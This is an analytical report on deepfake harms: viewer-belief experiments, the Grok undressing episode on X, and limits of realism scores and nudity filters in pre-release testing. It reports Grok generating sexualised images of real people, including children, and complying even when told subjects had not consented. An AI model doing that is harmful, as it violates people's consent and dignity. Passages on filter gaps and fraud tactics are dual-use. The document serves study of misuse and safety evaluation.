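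Private fakes can leak, because phones get lost, accounts get hacked, and people show things to their friends. Öhman's assumption of secrecy helps isolate a philosophical question, but no real image is guaranteed to stay secret. A developer deciding whether to let a generator make private nudes of real people has to consider leaks, and a convincing leaked picture can do damage that an obvious fake can't.

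Benn objects to the sexual use of a person's picture without consent, whether or not anyone alters it. Benn also argues that no sharp line separates photographs from deepfakes, since Victorian portrait studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists. A sceptic could use the same history to argue that altering pictures of people is ordinary, so deepfakes need no special moral category. That seems right about alteration, but the studios' customers had come in for a flattering portrait, so their case differs from the use Benn objects to.

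Even people who think that B wronged A may not want anyone to stop B. *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights* starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which society may interfere with what a person does only to prevent harm to others. If Öhman's deepfake harms nobody, the principle protects B. An evaluator who counts only harm would give that deepfake a score of zero, however real it looked. But a developer who accepted Benn's argument would refuse to make either that deepfake or the crude version.

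## Can a fake damage someone's reputation when viewers know it is fake?

People can think less of someone after watching a fake video of them, even if they doubt the video or have read a warning that it is fake. Experimenters have found this with politicians and with invented private individuals. Warnings usually weaken the effect, and in one large study the effect faded within a week. None of these experiments appears to have used fake nudes, so they are only indirect evidence about *s*, the relative harm of a crude fake.

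### Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma

In 2021 Michael Hameleers and three colleagues ran the experiment they later published as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They recruited over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and showed each either a genuine political speech or a manipulated one. In the American fake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme speech against immigrants. Voice actors spoke the words, and both videos had small visual glitches.

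Participants answered questions at the start, two days later, and three days after that. Some read tips on spotting false news before they watched. Others read a point-by-point fact-check afterwards, and some saw the video twice.

In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that participants found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. The drop was largest among people who had supported the politician, since the opinions of those who already disliked Pelosi or Buma couldn't fall much further. It had mostly disappeared by the end of the week. Petrova doesn't give the size of these changes, so it's unclear whether the drop was big enough to change anyone's vote.

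These averages alone can't show that the people who recognised the fake were the ones who changed their minds. Suppose 80 viewers out of 100 recognise the fake and don't change their opinion, while the other 20 believe it and lower their rating by two points. The average rating falls by 0.4 even though most viewers disbelieve the video, but all the damage comes from those who believe it.

The fact-checks are better evidence that belief did not cause all the damage. They made participants even less likely to believe the videos, but opinions did not recover, even partly. In the United States, a second viewing lowered opinions further without making the claims more believable. The tips on spotting false news had almost no effect.

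Fact-checks do work in some settings. *Beyond Credibility* cites a 2025 experiment by Viorela Dan in which a journalist's fact-check reduced the damage that videos did to an invented politician's reputation. Viewers had no earlier feelings about the politician, which may have made the new impression easier to undo.

### When viewers get a warning first

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) put the warning before the video and separately analyzed the people who believed the warning. In their first experiment, 175 Americans watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, an invented local official, in a bar. One group read that the video was a deepfake and then heard Carter admit to taking a bribe. A control group got no warning and watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

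Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations. The warned group also thought Carter less suitable for a public job, by about the same margin. Fifty-two of the 75 warned participants said they thought the video was fake, and their guilt ratings also averaged 0.87. More than half of those 52 gave the confession as a reason for thinking Carter guilty.

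The second experiment, with 275 people, compared a general warning that deepfakes exist with a specific one about this video. The average guilt ratings were:

| Warning | Genuine video | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| Deepfakes exist | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| This video is a deepfake | 1.29 | 0.62 |

The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29. Compared with that, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning. About 37% of the effect therefore remained despite the warning, though each group had fewer than 50 people, so the true share could be quite different.

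In the third experiment, 223 people in the UK saw a vegan influencer, also invented, confess to eating meat. Those who saw the deepfake with a warning averaged 1.04, compared with 2.00 for those who saw a genuine video without a warning. Of the 30 warned viewers who agreed that the video was fake, half still relied on it to conclude that the influencer had eaten the burger.

These people may have been less irrational than they appear. Those who "knew" the video was fake seem to include some who answered only "maybe yes", and someone who is 60% sure that a confession is fake still has some reason to suspect the man confessing. Carter is also fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as the experimenters' way of telling them his story. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation showed that kind of confusion.

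In a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave participants more information. They ran two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, including a comment on road safety from a local politician called Christian Whittaker. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who said she had seen Whittaker driving the car. A warning that the video was a suspected deepfake lowered their ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who had seen no video.

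In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even with both the warning and the fraud convictions, the video still had about half the effect it had with the respected doctor and no warning. The warning said that the content was "likely to be false", so a viewer could reasonably stay a little suspicious of Whittaker, though perhaps not as suspicious as these viewers were.

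### When viewers spot the fake themselves

A crude fake usually comes without a warning, so viewers have to notice the flaws themselves. *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions* (Hughes, Fried and colleagues, 2021) describes seven studies with 2,558 participants in total. An unknown man called Chris said either very good or very bad things about himself in genuine or faked recordings. The fakes contained flaws, but they changed people's stated attitudes about 91% as much as the genuine recordings did.

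Participants who correctly identified a fake were still influenced by it. Their attitudes to Chris differed by 2.18 standard deviations depending on whether they had seen the flattering fake or the damning one. Among those who had also heard of deepfakes before the study, the difference was 1.98.

Those effects are huge, but they measure the difference between a good impression and a bad one. Without a group that saw a neutral video, we can't tell how far the damning fake lowered anyone's opinion. The identifications weren't very reliable either. Participants' balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the people who "spotted" the fake had probably guessed. Others may have become suspicious only when the researchers explained deepfakes and asked whether the video was one.

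### How a disbelieved image could still do damage

One explanation comes from psychologists' research on the continued influence effect. Someone who hears about an event builds a mental picture of what happened, in which the false information explains something, such as who was driving a car. A correction removes that piece without replacing it. People find the gap uncomfortable and fill it with whatever is available, including the information they have just learned is false. On this account, giving viewers another explanation should help. A school might do more good by telling pupils how a fake nude was made, and by whom, than by saying only that the picture wasn't real.

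The theory fits Whittaker's case well because nobody else was accused of driving the car, but it fits general impressions of people less well. Spearing and colleagues note that corrections often remove the effect of false information on how people judge someone's character, and suggest that an allegation about a specific incident is harder to correct.

Feelings could also persist without any belief, as Fisher argues they do in victims who see lifelike fakes of themselves. A viewer who felt anger or disgust at a familiar face in a fake scene may feel some of it again whenever the face appears. This would explain why the Pelosi video lowered opinions of Pelosi without making anyone more sympathetic to the riot. Hughes and colleagues also gave participants an Implicit Association Test, which uses sorting speed to infer how readily people link someone with good or bad things. The fakes had a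 large effect on this test too, even among people who had identified them as fake. But the effect can't depend on seeing the person's face, since Whittaker never appeared in the video that accused him.

Some viewers may accept that an image is fake and still suspect that there must be something behind it. Suppose a pupil thinks that one in ten classmates has sent someone a real nude, and that those who have are three times as likely to end up in a fake one. On seeing an obvious fake of a particular girl, the pupil should raise the odds that she has sent a real one:

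odds after = odds before × 3 = (1 : 9) × 3 = 3 : 9

The probability rises from 10% to 25%, although the pupil knows that the picture is fake. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption behind it is probably wrong. An app that needs a single clothed photograph works on anyone, so appearing in a fake is very weak evidence of what a person has done. If the multiplier is 1, the odds don't change. None of these experiments tested this explanation separately, but it could account for some of the blame that *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* describes women receiving even when others knew the content was fake.

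People may also remember what they saw but forget where it came from or that someone had discredited it. *Beyond Credibility* mentions this "sleeper effect", in which a message that didn't persuade anyone at first becomes persuasive later. The Pelosi and Buma results suggest the opposite, since the damage shrank over the week.

### Video compared with text

If a fake can do damage while viewers doubt it, making it more lifelike may not add much. Several experiments suggest that even replacing a written lie with a video adds little. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with industry partners and a professional actor to make deepfakes of the American senator Elizabeth Warren, which they placed in a social media feed alongside real stories. *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* reports that, in research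 with 5,724 respondents, deepfake videos deceived 42% of viewers, fake audio 44% and fake text 42%.

The videos did make people think less of Warren, but Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* explains that the effect was similar to that of other fake news and of ordinary attack advertisements. So a fake video can damage a politician's reputation, but a lie in a headline can do much the same damage.

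Amateur fakes gave a similar result. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, researchers asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with free-standing online tools, then tested them on 443 people. The false but plausible stories were about Irish politicians such as Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. The videos gave some viewers false memories and made people less willing to vote for the politicians, but they weren't consistently more effective than text, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text*.

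Dan's experiment is an exception, because videos implying a scandal damaged the invented politician and text alone did not. Sexual images could well be another exception, because a sentence can convey everything that matters about a senator's supposed remark, but a rumour that a classmate posed naked doesn't show her body to the whole class.

### Crude edits compared with AI fakes

Researchers who compare simple fakes with sophisticated ones usually use "cheapfakes" as the simple ones. These are videos altered with ordinary editing, such as cutting them or adding sound from elsewhere. A cheapfake is not necessarily crude, because the word refers to the editing method, and a skilful cut can be harder to notice than an AI-generated mouth.

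In *Beyond Credibility*, Austrian participants each saw one of four posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The first was a genuine interview clip about Christianity in Europe. The second paired the same clip with a false caption saying that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. The third, a cheapfake, added her real voice from a different interview. The fourth, a deepfake, used an imitator's voice and an app that changed her lip movements.

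Viewers found the deepfake the least credible of the four, about one point below the genuine clip on a seven-point scale. Yet it did the most damage to her reputation for integrity. Her average integrity rating was 4.06 after the genuine clip, 3.85 after the false caption, 3.75 after the cheapfake and 3.54 after the deepfake. Only the deepfake differed reliably from the genuine clip, by 0.30 standard deviations. The gap between the cheapfake and the deepfake was small enough to be chance, so these results don't show that only AI fakes do damage. Dan found damage with both techniques.

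*Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024) also reports that people found deepfakes less credible than cheapfakes with a similar anti-immigration message. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 Americans and Dutch people that varied what a deepfake of a prominent Democrat said. Viewers found the implausible statements less credible than the plausible ones, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician. An evaluator who used credibility to rank the videos by reputational harm would have got the order backwards. However, the implausible statements were probably also more shocking, so a few viewers who believed them could have greatly lowered the average opinion of the politician.

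None of these experiments changed only the technical quality of a fake and then measured the effect on the person's reputation. That would require keeping the words, voice and scene the same and making one version visibly worse. Some researchers have deliberately distorted videos and found that this can make them less credible, but they measured credibility and learning rather than opinions of the person shown. The psychologist Robert Nash came close in 2018, using believable and unbelievable doctored photographs of public events. *Beyond Credibility* cites this work as evidence that even a badly doctored photograph can distort what people remember, but the work concerned events rather than anyone's reputation.

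Viewers may also miss visible flaws. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2021) showed a deepfake of a Dutch politician to some of their 278 participants, and those participants' attitudes to the politician worsened. The University of Amsterdam (2020) described the video's quality as "not optimal" and said the team was surprised that most viewers accepted it as genuine. A fake that looks crude to an evaluator may still damage someone's reputation by fooling viewers.

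### From politicians to private people

Most of this evidence concerns politicians. The main exceptions are Chris and the vegan influencer, and neither appeared in anything sexual. All these fakes made the person seem to have said or done something objectionable. A fake nude is different, because a viewer who learns that it is fake also learns that the person in it is a victim. Some viewers will feel sympathy for the victim, which nobody had much reason to feel for John Carter, but others will blame the victim anyway.

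How much viewers already know about the person probably matters too. Americans had decades of information about Pelosi to fall back on as their memory of the video faded. An employer who searches for an applicant's name and finds a fake may know almost nothing else about her, and so is more like the people who had just met Chris. Classmates know her well and may be better at dismissing the picture, but Pelosi's supporters also knew Pelosi well, and their opinions of her fell the most.

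The effect fades with time, but that is less reassuring for a private person than for a politician months from an election. An employer who turns someone down won't reopen the decision when the bad impression wears off a few days later. Pupils at a school may see the picture repeatedly and talk about it between viewings. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* reports that, among 8,070 people in eight countries, those who had already seen a viral deepfake were more likely to believe it. The researchers didn't control who had seen it before, so people who come across more deepfakes may just be more inclined to believe them. In the Pelosi experiment, researchers did control the number of viewings, and repetition made the damage worse but didn't increase belief.

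A small change in opinion can also have larger consequences for a private person. If a fake lowers a politician's rating by 0.30 standard deviations, most voters will vote as they would have anyway. But a job applicant depends on one manager, and a drop of that size could decide the choice between two candidates with almost identical records. The manager could also know that the picture is fake, think no less of the applicant, and still choose the other candidate to avoid awkward questions from clients. Rating scales like the ones in these experiments would not record that harm.

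## What happened when Grok made sexualized images in public?

At the end of December 2025, users of the social media site X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results as public replies. Few readers there can have thought the pictures were real, since the thread showed both the request and the chatbot's name on the answer, but women who found themselves in the pictures were still distressed.

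### Eleven days of images

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and owned X at the time. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, X added Grok in December 2024. Paying subscribers could tag the chatbot in a post, ask it to edit an image and get the result as a public reply. A year later, X opened image generation to everyone. On December 31, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to January 8, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

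The best-known estimate of how many were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made in eleven days, starting on December 29. With help from AI software, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, a figure that The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces. It then scaled up:

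12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the rate as 190 a minute. The center also estimated that more than 23,000 images showed children in a sexualized way. That estimate is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The center counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that the center did not assess whether the people shown had consented. A picture that a user requested of himself in swimming trunks would therefore count towards the estimated three million, so the number of images that abused somebody must be lower.

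Other counts used different definitions. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Even the lowest of these figures is very large. By comparison, MrDeepFakes, once among the biggest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, though a video takes more work than a picture.

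### What the people depicted said

Samantha Smith posted on X about a picture that Grok had altered to remove her clothing. According to the newspaper Dawn, she told the BBC that she felt "dehumanised", and that although the body wasn't hers, "it looked like me and it felt like me". Other women replied to her post that the same had happened to them. Then other users asked Grok to make more pictures of her.

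Julie Yukari posted a New Year's Eve photograph of herself in a red dress with her cat, and within hours nude images of her had spread across the site (Olson, 2026, *Elon Musk AI's Fake Nudes Are a Provocation Too Far*). The campaigner Jess Davies, whom Grok also undressed, recalls that users called the women sexist names and blamed them for the abuse (Davies, 2026, *Grok deepfakes*). Another woman wrote on January 5 about a picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". Her complaint was about consent and Smith's was partly about likeness, and neither depends on a viewer believing the image was real.

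Four people are suing xAI under pseudonyms in a federal court in San José. KQED summarises their allegations, on which no court has yet ruled. A woman from South Carolina posted a fully clothed photograph on January 2 and found Grok's altered version the next day. A plaintiff from Ohio counted at least six altered images in two days. A man from New Jersey posted a shirtless photograph and found two altered versions. All three reported the pictures to X. The fourth, who is not alleged to use X, says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child, and nobody posted those on X, so they were not among the public replies that outsiders could count.

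### Restrictions, investigations and lawsuits

X restricted image generation to paying users on January 8, which sharply reduced the number of images. About a week later, it said that no one, not even paying users, could use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that this rule applied worldwide, while a wider block on such images covered only places where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. Reuters later found that Grok sexualized people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

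Regulators have moved slowly. The European Commission opened an investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by December 3, when the EU's new ban on "nudification" tools was taking effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had published. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform a "low risk item".

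The British regulator, Ofcom, opened its case on January 12. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. The case therefore concerns the company that provides X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that in October the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate image abuse. Ofcom has made no provisional finding. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

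In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026. The defendants include SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February. Both states rely on consumer protection law and accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Oregon also argues that offering the tool with such weak safeguards was unlawful. X's safety team replied that X prohibits explicit images of real people made without consent, and that users had deliberately bypassed its protections. xAI had already taken that position in court in July, when it sued a user for the first time, over child sexual abuse material he had allegedly made with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In San José, xAI has asked the judge to pause the pseudonymous plaintiffs' case and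 move it to Texas.

### What continued after January

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied Grok's behavior after the restrictions. X had refused their request for official access to its data, so they set up ten accounts that visited Grok's public replies page at random times between February 19 and March 27. They collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available for 50,041 of those conversations.

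An AI model, Qwen3.5, read each conversation and compared the pictures. It flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have explicitly requested synthetic intimate imagery and Grok seemed to have complied. One annotator then checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding those lowers the rate to 2.94%. The range from 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only this doubt about consent, so the true rate could lie outside it if the annotator was too strict or too lenient.

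The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so they don't show whether the restrictions reduced abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 65% of images included anyone in swimwear, whereas Fontana and colleagues' 3% counted only cases with an explicit request to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. They did find that it continued, with confirmed cases appearing throughout the five weeks and exceeding 4% of image conversations on several days.

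Users mostly asked Grok to change an existing photograph rather than create a sexual picture from scratch. They wanted different or less clothing, another pose, a changed body or an altered scene, and three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. The abuse targeted a single person in 85.9% of cases, and 80.9% of targets looked feminine. Even the two most frequently targeted celebrities each appeared in only 28 conversations.

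The AI model labelled 22.7% of the targets as private individuals. Fontana and colleagues consider this figure conservative, because the model may have labelled some private people as content creators. But in a check, its labels for people's public roles were right only 52% of the time, and the human checkers often disagreed with each other. The real share could be well above or below 22.7%, although private people were clearly among the targets.

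### From four steps to one

Fontana and colleagues argue that Grok changed how this kind of abuse works. Until then, someone who wanted to make and publish a sexual fake of a real person usually had to:

1. find a capable tool, such as a "nudify" app or an adapted model;
2. get a photograph of the person and upload it;
3. generate the image in private;
4. post it somewhere else.

Each step took some effort or knowledge, and the maker could stop after any of them. On X, the photograph and the tool were already in the thread. A user could choose a target, make the picture and publish it by typing one reply, because Grok posted its answer publicly.

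The change matters partly because Grok's public replies shared each image automatically, while Thorn's survey of young people found that some people who make fakes never share them. The replies also often appeared beneath the victim's own post, where she and her followers were likely to see them. Someone using an app would have had to find that audience.

It also made repetition easy. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, but 170 of those users accounted for 56.2% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth, or about 34 cases each, in just a sample of Grok's conversations.

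The four steps had not disappeared everywhere. After January, users of Grok's X account had to pay, which restored a small obstacle. On the app and website, making an image and publishing it were still separate steps. Researchers could easily find and count the images on X because Grok had posted them publicly under its own name. They can rarely do this with pictures that schoolchildren send each other on disappearing-message apps.

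Reporting a picture may not have undone much of this. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of X in which the site promptly removed images reported for copyright infringement, but after three weeks had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity. If that was still true in January 2026, an image that took seconds to publish could have stayed up for weeks after its target reported it.

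### What tests before release would have shown

If a tester had scored the realism of Grok's pictures before X opened the feature to everyone, the score would probably have been high, since The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* describes the images as photorealistic. A developer who treated high realism as dangerous would have been right to worry. But the tester would have given the same model the same score in a private chat window, where it could not have published anything. The score also would not have predicted that the number of images would rise about fourteenfold after Musk's post, and none of the accounts attributes this rise to better pictures. The number fell again when X began charging, although a paywall doesn't change picture quality.

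An uplift test comparing Grok's best picture with the best from an existing "nudify" app might have shown no uplift. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X's problem with AI-made sexual images went well beyond Grok. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform", a list that does not include image quality.

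Testers who timed volunteers would have noticed how easy the images were to make, but they would have missed much of what happened, because volunteers do as they are asked. A timed test can't show how many people will want to try the feature after a celebrity jokes about it, and it is unlikely to include anyone like the nine heaviest users. To anticipate either, the testers would have needed to release the feature to a small group first and watch how people used it, or to assume the worst about demand.

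A nudity filter would have stopped some of the abuse, probably including the images of Yukari, but it would have missed much of the rest because bikinis and underwear are not nudity. In Fontana and colleagues' data, only 42.2% of the abusive conversations involved a request to remove clothing or expose more of the body, and some of those requests were for much less than nudity. The share may have been higher in early January, before X tightened its filters. Fontana and colleagues conclude that a system that checks only for nudity or explicit words will miss much of this abuse.

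Some of the worst images were not the most revealing. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes Grok putting a bikini on the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed, and accepting a request to put a Holocaust survivor in a bikini with a swastika on it. A filter that allows ordinary holiday photos of people in bikinis would have trouble catching the first image, because the offence lies in who the woman was and what had happened to her.

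A filter also has to distinguish real people from imaginary ones. Musk wrote in January that Grok was supposed to allow topless pictures of imaginary adults but not of real ones. Software that checks only the finished picture can't reliably apply this rule, because an invented woman and an edited photograph of a neighbour may look equally lifelike. It would have to compare the output with the photograph the user started from. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation, including the original picture and the combined effect of several small edits, before publishing anything.

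A bad choice of test may not have caused the scandal, since there is no sign that xAI relied on a realism score or went ahead because of a reassuring uplift test. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and a good measure may help no more than a poor one if a developer has nobody to act on it. The case supports a narrower criticism of realism scores, that even an accurate one would have left out the features that made Grok unusual.

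### Deception and realism in the Grok images

The Grok case is good evidence that a sexual fake can distress the person in it without deceiving its audience. Viewers in the thread could often read the instruction that produced the picture, which gave them more information than a label usually does. Kugler and Pace had found that onlookers condemn pornographic deepfakes even when they are labeled. Their experiment lacked the view of people who were depicted, which Smith and the other women provide.

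Even here, deception may have caused some of the harm. Anyone could save a picture and send it on without the thread that showed Grok had made it, and an employer or relative who received it might have believed it was real. Some of the women may also have feared these later viewers more than those who had watched Grok make the picture. Fontana and colleagues did not track the images after Grok posted them.

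We can learn much less from the case about whether realism matters. Grok's pictures were openly fake but lifelike, and Smith's remark that the picture looked and felt like her fits Alex Fisher's view that a lifelike image can upset someone who knows it is fake. If Grok had put the women's heads on cartoon bodies, the women might have been much less upset, or the mockery and lack of consent might have upset them just as much. Nobody ran that comparison, so the case gives no value for *s*, which compares crude fakes with convincing ones.

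There is also no good count of how many people the images harmed. The women who spoke to journalists or went to court are probably among those who minded most, and some of the people in the three million pictures may never have seen them. Others may have laughed, as Musk did at the picture of himself, but he had chosen to post that one. Musk was also among the targets Fontana and colleagues identified most often in images that other users requested, but they did not ask any of the targets how they felt.

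## For which harms does realism matter?

Realism matters most for harms that depend on deception. An employee who doubts that the caller is the chief executive won't send the money, so the relative harm of a crude fake, *s*, is close to 0 for this kind of fraud. A more general argument for scoring realism is that a generator that can make convincing pictures can also make clumsy ones, so greater realism makes new harms possible without removing old ones. Developers can also measure realism before release.

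That is a sound reason to include realism in an evaluation. Whether an evaluator can rely on realism depends on how much of the harm comes from deception, and on whether realism or something else led so many people to start making abusive images.

### Fraud

In November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over the theft of about $129 million from companies. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a scheme that used deepfake voices and video to impersonate executives and lawyers. No court has ruled on the charges.

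The indictment quotes an email that an employee of a large New York investment bank received in October 2024, apparently from the bank's chief executive. It came through an electronic signature service, with a confidentiality agreement attached and the name of an outside lawyer to call. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that the fake lawyer's most effective line was the one that gave the employee a reason not to ask anyone else. Someone who has just promised to keep a deal secret can't check it with a colleague, and may accept a voice the colleague would recognise as wrong.

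Realism also isn't the only thing that determines how much a gang can steal:

takings = attempts × success rate × average payment

If the gang makes 2,000 attempts with a 1% success rate and an average payment of $500,000, it takes $10 million. If better voices double the success rate, it takes $20 million. It also takes $20 million if the voices stay the same but cheaper software lets it make 4,000 attempts. Prosecutors allege that the group in New York targeted thousands of companies.

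The 2025 edition of the FBI's annual report on internet crime was the first to count AI-related complaints. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime. But PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that the count covers complaints that referred to AI, so it includes scams in which a chatbot wrote the messages and nobody faked a face or voice.

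Investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million in AI-linked fraud losses that the FBI reported for 2025, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Scammers can run these with fake profiles and text as well as with fake videos of public figures. Business email compromise, in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, cost more than $30 million. PPC Land's *ai linked fraud costs americans 893 million fbi reports for 2025* puts losses from "distress scams", where a cloned voice imitates a relative in an emergency, at more than $5 million. The FBI thinks its AI figures could be too low, and victims may well not know that a scammer used AI. Cloned voices cost people money, but these figures don't show how much less people would have lost if the voices had been less realistic.

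A realism test for fraud would also need to use the same medium as the fraud. Some applicants have used deepfake video in online job interviews, where the face has to move convincingly while the applicant answers questions. A high score for still photographs wouldn't show that a model can generate such video.

### Forged evidence and false news

Forged evidence has to convince a judge, a jury or an official. In September 2025, a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out the housing case Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video as a witness's testimony. The witness in the video spoke in a monotone and kept repeating the same expressions. The video's crudeness probably prevented the harm, since a better fake might have stayed in evidence. One failed attempt can't show how often forgeries succeed, and successful ones are hard to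 count because they go unnoticed.

False news also works mainly by being believed, although a fake can lower viewers' opinions of a politician even when they doubt it. But realism may add less here than it seems to. In the research on fake stories about Elizabeth Warren, deepfake videos deceived no more viewers than plain text did. A video generator could therefore score very high on realism and still help a propagandist little more than plain text would. Pictures probably matter more for events that people would expect to see pictures of, such as an explosion.

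### Extortion

Extortion depends on deception less directly. The person depicted knows that the image is fake, and gives in out of fear of what other people will think. Suppose the victim expects a share *q* of recipients to believe the image. Let the damage be 1 if everyone believes it and *d* if nobody does. The damage that the victim expects is then:

expected damage = *q* + (1 − *q*)*d*

Suppose people believe a fake image with probability *q*, and it does damage of 1 if they believe it and *d* if they don't. If *d* is 0, raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the threat four times as bad. If *d* is 0.5, the same change raises the expected damage by only half, from 0.6 to 0.9. If *d* is 1, realism makes no difference, because the victim dreads the picture being shared whether or not anyone believes it. The threat's effect also depends on the victim's own guess at *q*. A frightened teenager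 may guess far too high, in which case a poor fake could work about as well as a good one.

Blackmailers already use fabricated images against children. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites an analysis of reports of financial sexual extortion. Among the reports that made the blackmailer's tactics clear, 11% involved threats using fabricated sexual images of the child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation with legal permission to search for child sexual abuse material, has heard from girls threatened this way, and its report *Harm without limits* (2026) describes them as terrified that their parents or peers would see the pictures. Neither source compares more and less realistic fakes, so they don't show how much of the fear came from realism.

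Children in the UK can ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) reports that by October the service had received 420 reports in 2026 from children who thought someone had faked or altered the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Sextortion reports to the service have also passed their 2025 total, and 95% involve boys, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. But blackmailers also use genuine images, so a rise in sextortion doesn't measure the rise in fakes.

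### The surge after 2022

The best historical argument for tracking realism comes from *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). It argues that image generators crossed a threshold in 2022, when ordinary users could first make photorealistic pictures quickly and with little skill, and that abuse surged as a result. Until then, AI models had often produced pictures that looked synthetic.

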